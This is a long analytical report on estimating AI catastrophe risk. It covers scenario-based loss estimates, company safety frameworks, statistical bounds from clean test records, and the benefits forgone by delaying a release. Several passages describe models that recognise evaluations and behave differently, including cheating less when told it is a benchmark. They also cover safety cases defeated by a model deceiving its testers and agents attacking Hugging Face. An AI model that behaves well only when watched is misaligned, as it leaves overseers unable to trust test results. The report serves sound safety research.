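X(t) is the total loss from catastrophes up to time t, and N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then. They arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and a quiet decade makes the next one neither more nor less likely. Zᵢ is the loss from catastrophe number i. The losses are independent of one another and of the timing, with an average of ξ, so the average loss per year is λ × ξ. A fuller version of the model has extra terms for gradual change, but the loop omits them by design, so it can find only sudden disasters.

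An analyst who uses only past losses estimates λ by dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of years on record, and ξ by averaging the losses. For an attack like the one in Atlanta, the record contains no events. The estimated rate is zero and there are no losses to average. Now suppose, with invented figures, that underwriters expect such an attack once in 1,000 years and put the loss at $20 billion. That adds $20 million a year. The estimator that Carpenter and colleagues propose, the "process-knowable risk estimate", is the sum of the two parts:

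λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

The analyst who ignores the stories may still pick up some of the imagined risk from the news or from colleagues. If she picks up a share π of it, her estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

If π is one quarter, she counts $5 million a year in losses and misses $15 million. She also underestimates how widely the losses could vary. When there are several kinds of catastrophe, her underestimates add up. The paper shows that speculation helps most in the early rounds and when such analysts are slow to improve on their own.

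This result is weaker than it looks. The formula compares her estimate with the underwriters' figure rather than the true risk, which nobody knows. The basic model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, so their figure is right on average. Neither party counts catastrophes that nobody has imagined. The model does show that a record with no events gives an estimate of zero however large the danger is, and that estimating the danger therefore requires some other source of information.

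The Atlanta exercise also supports the proposal only in part. Insurers had to estimate losses but not probabilities, which is half of what the underwriters would have to do. People had feared radioactive car bombs for years before anyone wrote the story, so the story added a place and a scale to a familiar kind of harm. We don't yet know whether the loop would turn up unfamiliar kinds. Carpenter and colleagues have worked out the theory but not run the loop on AI, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

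### Keeping writers and underwriters apart

A skilled writer can make almost any disaster feel likely. If the writers also set the probabilities, the quality of their stories will affect the estimates. Separate underwriters can accept that a disaster would unfold as the story describes and still conclude that it almost certainly won't happen.

The paper also considers what happens if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. It defines a "red line event" as one whose expected loss is large enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI. A single inflated estimate could push the total past that threshold, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to offset it. An analyst who had never looked at the stories might then estimate the risk more accurately. If the underwriters instead grow more careful as the claimed disaster gets bigger, the loop corrects for the fear.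 The method therefore depends on their skill, which is hard to judge for AI because insurers learn from claims and there are none for catastrophes that have not happened.

Carpenter and colleagues list other problems. Real attacks tend to cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and a failure in the power grid can spread to transport and finance, which violates the model's assumption that catastrophes arrive independently. Writers are drawn to stories that resemble ones they know. Publishing the stories could help attackers, and it could help a misaligned AI system, which might choose harms that its overseers have not imagined and are not watching for. Some stories should therefore stay secret, but then fewer people can check or build on them.

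They also claim that even biased speculation gives a better estimate of risk than none, as long as it produces new scenarios. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of frightened underwriters. Biased stories can still suggest useful tests and defences, because using them this way doesn't require anyone to believe the risk estimates.

### What developers commit to

Most leading developers now publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company watches for and how it will respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, while a minority add other risks, such as large-scale discrimination. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updating among the features it finds across companies, and in 2025 several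 developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and systems that copy themselves. These additions were sensible, but researchers had been writing about all three for years.

New dangers are hard to add to such a list because a risk has to meet certain conditions first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta stand out for publishing their conditions: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already present without the AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Having conditions is reasonable, because a company can't prepare for every fear that anyone voices, and it can't set a level at which it must act if it can't measure the risk.

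Nobody can call a danger plausible until someone has described how it would come about, or measure it until someone has built a test. A danger that nobody has described therefore fails both conditions, even though nobody has judged it to be small. Before July 2026, a proposal to guard against agents organising themselves through folder names would probably have failed them too. Cohere leaves out autonomy and self-replication because it considers the research immature and often lacking a clear account of how harm would follow. That criticism is fair, but Cohere is treating the lack of good studies as a reason not to look. A company could still require dangers to be plausible and measurable before they trigger formal limits, and keep a second list, without those conditions, of things to investigate. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework came close to this. It set up a team effort to find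 new categories of risk and described the existing ones as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve scored 0 per cent on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. Amazon and G42 mention that testing may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process for finding them. The median score for risk identification overall, including known risks, was 16 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 32 per cent. Companies did a little better on watching for new risks after release. Meta describes workshops and regular exercises for this, and scored 75 per cent for its plans to update its assessments with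 what it learns. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, not their behaviour. Anthropic, for example, earned no credit for the open-ended testing it described in a 2022 research paper, because the assessment counted only commitments in the framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that was scored, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the zeros are best read as describing what companies had promised by 2025.

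The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks. For that area it uses SaferAI's indicators, but its own panel of experts decides the grades. The panel gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, and failed DeepSeek and Mistral. Each grade covers risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance together, so a company can get a respectable grade with no method for finding unknown risks.

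The European Union asks for more in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that do must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Every signatory must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also carry out a structured search for other dangers and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

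The Code also covers more sources of risk than most company frameworks do. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it covers a model's abilities, its tendencies (such as making things up), what its set-up allows it to do, and the context of its use. They find that company frameworks deal mainly with abilities and tendencies and cover set-up and context less. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, depended heavily on set-up. A signatory could still meet the Code's requirements with a superficial search, so their effect depends a lot on how closely the AI Office reads what companies send it.

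### How a search goes wrong

People searching for new harms often imagine only those that resemble past losses. Incident databases encourage this because they are a convenient place to start. Ziosi and colleagues note that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may hold the incidents that attracted attention rather than the most likely or the worst. In a list limited this way, every scenario resembles something that has already happened, none is much worse than the worst case on record, and new entries appear only after an accident. A reviewer can check for this by asking for the date of the first known incident behind each entry. If every entry has one, the team has only collected known types of incident.

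Detailed stories cause a different error. Each detail makes a story easier to picture, and people tend to treat what they can easily picture as likely, but each added detail can only make the event less probable. A radioactive car bomb at one corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is far less likely than one in some American city within the next ten years. Underwriters who rate the exact story should give a figure close to zero, which is of little use. To give a useful figure, they have to rate the whole class of events the story stands for, and the agency has to say how wide that class is. Carpenter and colleagues do not settle how much detail is enough.

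An outsider can look for three signs that a probability estimate is inflated: the people who wrote the story also supplied the estimate, one dramatic scenario accounts for most of the total, and the estimate rose when the writers added detail. A developer can test for the last of these by asking one group to estimate the event's probability from a single-sentence description and another group to estimate it from the full story. If the second group gives the higher probability, the story's added detail is raising the estimate.

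Finally, a long list can make people feel that they have covered everything. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests, divides AI risk into 94 dimensions, including robots, scientific research and human extinction. Such a list helps a team check that it has not forgotten a known danger, but its length doesn't show how many unknown dangers remain. Carpenter and colleagues admit that their method carries this risk, because someone who has worked through many rounds of speculation may underestimate what is left, while someone who has done none may assume that a great deal is left. The experiment with reasons why a car won't start suggests that underestimating is common.

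A team is probably mistaking a longer list for a more complete one if the list grows mainly by splitting old entries, if its allowance for "other" shrinks each time the list gets longer, or if it defends a release by the number of risks it has covered. A more informative test is to have new reviewers list harms without seeing the team's list, then count how many of theirs are missing from it. If new reviewers keep adding new kinds of harm, the search is far from finished, and the rate at which they add them gives some indication of how many remain.

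## Estimating how much the search has missed

A developer has to stop searching at some point and judge how much danger may be left. By then it usually has a record of the tests the model passed, a log of the failures it showed, and perhaps a calculated probability of disaster. Statisticians can use each of these to estimate what the search missed. The arithmetic is short, but each estimate rests on assumptions that tend not to hold for AI systems.

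### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the developer has run the new model on 20,000 test tasks and seen no serious failure. If the model fails on a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/20,000, or 0.00015, and lower when p is higher, so the developer can take 0.00015 as an upper limit on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. For n tests without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

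*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule when a side effect never appeared in their trials. A drug that caused no liver damage in 3,000 patients may still cause it in up to one patient in 1,000. The limit matters more for AI because AI is used at a larger scale. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate of 0.00015 allows up to 1,500 serious failures a day. The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true number may be zero. But to lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a serious failure, as many tasks as its customers run in three days.

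Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the usefulness of safety tests depends on how common the harm is, though some critics conclude that the tests are close to worthless. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a given rate of harmful answers produces none during a test.

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
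|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to them, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Most public tests are about this size, which is large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

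Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from a small test by measuring the probability of a harmful answer instead of recording whether the model passes or fails. A request that a model refuses a hundred times in a row may still have a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. They measure this chance for every request in the test, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest to the much larger number of requests the model will receive in use. When they used 900 requests to predict how risky the most dangerous of 90,000 would be, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. Someone has to specify the harmful answer beforehand, so the method improves estimates for harms already identified but can't find new ones.

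Dangers that take an agent several steps need a different calculation. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and that failed all ten of its test runs at each one. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make after deployment while its chance of completing the task stays below 1 per cent. The test results support 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The agents that attacked Hugging Face saved what they learned on a shared message board, which puts them closer to the second case.

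### Tests that resemble each other more than they resemble use

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent. But test writers often produce prompts by varying a template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The developer's 20,000 tasks are then worth about 5,900 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1,500 failures a day to 5,100. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation, but there is no doubt that correlation between the results raises the ceiling.

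Failures in use are correlated as well. Every customer runs the same model, so a trick that one person discovers and posts online works for thousands of others the same day. An average of 1,500 failures a day could mean about that many every day, which staff can handle, or none for months and then several hundred thousand at once.

A hidden common cause makes estimates even less accurate for tasks with several steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of an agent that either has what it needs for the whole task or lacks it entirely. Suppose one agent in ten has it. Testing two steps separately gives a success rate of 10 per cent for each, and multiplying these rates gives 1 per cent for completing both. The true figure is 10 per cent, because an agent that manages the first step always manages the second.

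The difference between tests and use is harder to correct for. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests from users, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is partly deliberate, since the tests imitate attackers and most users are not attackers. Nobody has a large public collection of real attacks, so we don't know how well the tests imitate them. Without some reason to think that tests and use are alike, a test that finds no failures sets no upper limit on failures in use, because every failure might come from a type of request that the test left out.

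### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that closely copies real work can mislead if the model can tell the difference. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked its recognition of a test to something it chose to do, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema finds the wording of the figures confusing and complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether recognising a test makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

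Experiments on the effect have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in a situation that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt opened with a line saying it was a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). peralice calls this work, which took a couple of days and covered one task, very tentative. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher describes editing the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Covert misbehaviour rose when the team removed remarks about being tested and fell when it added them.

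*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the other direction. All six models studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results a great deal, and giving it a false purpose changed them in the opposite direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who also found that models which mention being tested behave much as they otherwise would.

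The effect varies with the model and the test, and it can go either way. As a possible explanation, *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. A developer can tolerate tests that make a model look worse than it is, but tests that make it look better undermine the rule of three. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the new model recognises every test and behaves well only when it does. Such a model would pass all 20,000 tasks, as a safe model would. The clean record therefore leaves the 5 per cent chance almost unchanged, and a million more tests of the same kind would not reduce it.

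If the model recognises only some of the tests, and the developer can tell which, the developer can still use the rest to estimate the maximum number of failures. With 43 per cent recognised, 11,400 tasks would remain and the maximum would be about 2,600 failures a day. But this estimate depends on the developer reading the model's internal signals correctly. The tests for the most serious dangers may also be the easiest to recognise, because they look least like ordinary work.

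An OpenAI researcher goes further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would act if humans could no longer constrain them. This is too pessimistic about testing in general, since Hsu and Arnesen could check their tests against real use and measure the gap. The argument is more convincing for models that are really beyond human control, because no developer can observe such a model and then decide whether to release it.

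### Kinds of failure seen only once

Failures that do happen carry some information about those that have not happened yet. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out how to use it during the Second World War, while breaking the German Enigma cipher. Suppose the developer has logged 1,000 failures in a trial with customers, and its staff have sorted them into kinds. Sixty of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

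f₁/n = 60/1,000 = 6 per cent

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of failures. To see why this works, take one failure out of the log at random and pretend that it is the next to arrive. In 60 cases out of 1,000, none of the remaining 999 is of the same kind, so it would have been a surprise.

The 6 per cent is a share of failures, not of tasks. If the model fails on one task in 10,000 and customers run 10 million tasks a day, they will see 1,000 failures a day. On the first day, about 60 of those will be of kinds that nobody has logged.

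Software engineers already use this estimate to decide when to stop testing a program. *STADS* (2018) treats the tester as an ecologist estimating how many species remain uncaught. The method works even when testing has exposed no error, because testers can classify the program's behaviours instead of its errors. An error would count as a new behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out.

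The estimate is less exact than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz: with probability 1 − γ, the estimate is off by no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

With 1,000 failures and 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error is 16 percentage points, so the developer can guarantee only that the true figure is below about 22 per cent. This margin has to cover every possible pattern of failures, and the error is usually much smaller. But to guarantee an error of at most one point, the developer would need a log of roughly 260,000 failures.

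The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect of such choices in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 categories, and sorting the same recordings by sensor tilt and intensity of movement as well gave 78. As the categories got finer, a larger share of everyday use fell into thinly covered ones. With still finer categories, about 95 per cent of everyday use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. Likewise, a developer will get a reassuring estimate if it files all wrong medical advice under one heading, and an alarming one if it files the advice by illness. A reasonable rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the same fix would prevent both, and to settle the kinds before anyone has seen the estimate.

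Good-Turing also counts a rude reply and a working cyberattack as one failure each. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each kind of failure by how serious it is, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind that has never occurred. If 59 of the 60 new failures on the first day are trivial and one does lasting damage, the 6 per cent estimate was accurate but of little help. The estimate also applies only to people who use the model as the trial customers did, and those customers may not have included any attackers.

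The same count works on outside reviewers' lists, using the share of all entries that only one reviewer named. The result will probably be too low because reviewers share blind spots.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

For the worst outcomes there are no failures to count, so assessors have to rely on an argument that disaster is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the probability such an argument yields holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument's being sound. Then

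P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of disaster. Multiplying the last two chances gives a risk of one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times what the report calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

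A one in a thousand chance of error is not a harsh estimate for experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

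One objection is that a mistake could equally well have made the risk look too high. That is true of most estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the truth to be lower. Another is that the formula would forbid everything, since no argument is certain, not even the argument that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Like Kaplan and Garrick's defence of nuclear reactors, this reply works only where there is no more reason to fear one option than the other.

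Independent arguments help a great deal. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, physicists argued that such a hole would evaporate, that one that did not would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the same process would already have destroyed old stars. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real.

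AI developers find it hard to do the same because their arguments tend to share a premise. Suppose a safety case has three parts, each with a 5 per cent chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, all three parts fail in about one in 8,000 cases. But if all three assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and that assumption has a 2 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is at least 2 per cent.

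P(X | not A) is also likely to be higher for AI. If a safety case is wrong because the model deceived its testers, that deception is itself a reason to expect harm, whereas a slip in a physicist's algebra doesn't make black holes more dangerous. Nobody knows what figure to use for P(X | not A), so the formula can't supply the true risk, but it does show how reliable an argument has to be to support a very small risk estimate.

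### What survivors cannot observe

A safety argument in particle physics had this kind of flaw. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists argued that it was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. Five years after it opened, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers always find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are, because nobody is left to observe the other outcome. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

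Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct the flaw in this safety argument. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed quite late. From this they calculated that natural disasters of this type strike a planet at most about once in a billion years. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that this does not follow, because if disasters strike at a steady rate once a planet exists, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive long enough to have observers. The planet's date of formation would then be no guide to the rate.

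Tegmark and Bostrom make clear that the bound, even if it holds, does not in general cover man-made disasters. Their warning about survivors does apply to AI. Nobody could report human extinction after it happened, which weakens the argument people sometimes make that critics have feared each new generation of models and humanity is still here. For disasters that would leave survivors, the record is evidence, but there isn't much of it. Four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and if none of them had a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three catastrophes every four years. Smaller accidents and near misses are more useful evidence because people survive to count them.

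### What 270 million driverless miles established

Driverless cars are the best available test of these methods, because one company's cars have now driven far enough to compare their record with the theory. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

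By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's own analysis of those miles, which found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. At the national rates in the RAND report, human drivers would be involved in about 200 reported injuries over that distance, so chance can't explain a gap of that size. But they would be involved in only about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

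On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so the episode did not change the injury statistics. If Waymo's cars meet such a closure once every million miles, they would meet only 270 in 270 million miles. The software could mishandle one in ten of these without visibly changing the average injury rate.

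Anyone listing hazards for a driverless car would include road closures. But nobody could tell from the mileage how the software would handle a particular kind of closure, and because every car runs much the same software, several cars made the mistake together. The good record and the ban both seem justified. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating in cities, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

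Cars are also an easy case because miles and injuries are well defined, the cars do one job, and there are good comparison figures for human drivers. A general-purpose model has no unit of use comparable to a mile, its users keep finding new jobs for it, and a new version may arrive before anyone has finished measuring the old one.

### Claims a developer can defend

The developer can fairly state that this version of the model, with these safeguards, had no serious failures of the types it looked for in 20,000 tasks. It can also state that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 6,700, if the tasks were independent and real use resembled them. The developer should add how many of the tasks were variations on one another, how they differ from customers' work, and how often the model seemed to recognise a test. Kaur proposes that companies routinely publish most of this, and notes that doing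 so would take little effort because they already hold the data.

It can also claim that about 6 per cent of failures will be of new kinds, if it explains how it defined a kind and who took part in the trial. It may be able to claim that the new model is safer than the old one, but it needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

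A developer can't conclude from any of this that catastrophe is improbable. A clean record doesn't put a limit on the risk of harms that the tests could not have produced, and a calculated risk of one in a million is only as good as the argument behind it. Anyone who wants a figure for such harms has to take it from somewhere else, such as the underwriters' estimates in dark speculation, and should present it as a judgement. But a large risk isn't made more likely by the fact that tests can't exclude it, so a critic who puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent needs an argument for that number as much as the developer needs one for a number near zero.

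## Working out which benefits are at stake

Forecasts of AI's benefits usually describe the whole technology, such as how much it will add to economic growth or how many diseases it will help to cure. A developer deciding on a release controls much less than that. It chooses when one model reaches its users, and most of what AI will eventually do for people does not depend on that date. The figure that belongs in the decision is the marginal benefit, the gain from taking this decision now rather than its best alternative. A developer can work it out by asking five questions about each benefit it expects:

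1. What would people have without this release, from current models, from competitors or from a staged release?
2. Would a delay lose the gain or only postpone it?
3. Could a narrower or less capable system deliver it?
4. How good is the evidence for the forecast?
5. Is the gain money, longer life or protection from some other danger?

### The cost of waiting a year

Suppose the developer's economists expect the stronger model to be worth 200 billion dollars a year to its users indefinitely. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, which makes a dollar next year worth about 96 cents today, the whole stream is worth 200/0.04 = 5,000 billion dollars. An executive who opposes the twelve-month wait may say that it puts five trillion dollars at stake. But if the developer waits, the same stream simply starts a year later, and the cost is

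5,000 − 5,000/1.04 ≈ 192 billion dollars

Waiting means losing the first year's 200 billion in benefits, discounted, which is about 4 per cent of what the technology is worth.

Even 192 billion is too high if the economists compared the new model with having no AI, because users who wait still have the current model. If the current model already provides 150 of the 200 billion, waiting costs about 48 billion. A staged release that gave users half of the remaining gain in the first year would cut that to 24 billion. The developer can lose a lot even when the public loses little, because customers who switch to a competitor stop paying the developer but still get most of the benefit.

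The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the gain grows by 3 per cent a year. If it grows because the economy does, a year's delay still costs only the first year's gain. If the growth starts only on release, because businesses need time to learn how to use the model, the delay also reduces the gain in every later year. The gains are worth 200/(0.04 − 0.03) = 20,000 billion dollars, and delaying them all by a year costs 769 billion, nearly four times the first year's gain. The true cost is probably between these two figures, since businesses can do some of their learning on the current model.

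### Gains that a delay would lose

Money that arrives a year late keeps most of its value, but a drug that arrives a year late does nothing for the people who died waiting for it. If the drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, about 10,000 more people will die because of the delay. This is a serious argument for speed, but delaying an AI model by a year need not delay the drug by a year. Laboratory work and clinical trials take time however good the model is, and if there are already more promising drugs than can be tested, the model's release date may hardly matter.

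When a model could protect people from another danger, delaying its release can forfeit that benefit altogether. A vaccine that arrives after a pandemic has passed protects nobody from it, and a model that finds flaws in software is most useful before attackers have an equally good one. The developer can often provide much of this benefit by giving defenders early access, without a general release.

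A delay can also last much longer than planned. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names nuclear power and supersonic flight as inventions that work well but have had far less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears. If a one-year pause has a one in ten chance of becoming a twenty-year pause, the expected delay is 2.9 years. This risk is small when a developer sets its own release date and larger when a government imposes the pause by law. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warns that government intervention can destroy economic value and that regulations often backfire, but he also admits that there may be risks he has not considered.

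### What narrower systems can deliver

Some of the benefits credited to advanced AI do not need a general-purpose model. A weather service can forecast hurricanes with a model trained only on weather data, which cannot write attack code. Biologists already have AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so a developer that counts better protein structure predictions among the benefits of its new model has to show what the model adds to AlphaFold.

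Amodei calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He expects the largest gains from an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing and directing experiments. No narrow system could replace such an AI. Whether a narrow system could deliver a benefit therefore depends on the benefit, and a developer that lists "progress in medicine" as a single item cannot determine this.

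Amodei also writes that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable, because market forces drive them, while its risks depend much more on what people do. If so, one company's release date makes little difference to the benefits, at least in the long run. People who want to go faster can accept this and still object that some people will die waiting for a cure if it is delayed.

### Measured gains in software

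The best measurements come from programming, where nearly every step leaves a record. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly count more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. By this measure, AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level.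 However, these methods may understate a gain that grows with use.

Human reviewers could not keep up, so the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and automated review took over much of the work. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, which is reassuring, but the study does not show what the extra code was worth. The company gave its staff unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper limit than to an average.

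In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to trace the gains from AI coding tools through to finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in the first three months did not rise. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains may differ.

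The likely reason is that people still have to review and launch what AI writes. Demirer and colleagues model each stage of the work as a combination of the previous stage's output, X, and human effort, H, and estimate that one is a poor substitute for the other (an elasticity of 0.25). If the two have equal weight, which is a simplification, the formula is

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. A forecast will be far too high if it assumes that AI speeds up the whole business as much as it speeds up one task.

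Both studies compare using AI with not using it, whereas an AI developer needs to know what its next model will add. He and colleagues looked for extra gains among AI users after three model releases and found none that they could distinguish from chance. But few programmers still worked without AI by then, so the comparison was weak. In the other study, software releases rose by 10 per cent with autocomplete alone and by 30 per cent with all three generations of tools, so newer tools seem to add something. The data in both studies end in the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

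### Effects on the whole economy

Politicians and companies often present the construction of data centres as a benefit of AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. The estimate leaves out productivity gains from using AI, but Furman describes the signs of those as "debatable and not large". It also measures spending on data centres, which is part of the cost of AI and should not be counted as a benefit.

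The evidence on productivity is mixed. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the economist Chad Syverson reports that US output per hour has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. If the faster growth lasted ten years, income per person would be 7 per cent higher than otherwise. But the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also think most of the acceleration has earlier causes, though they consider large effects likely in the future.

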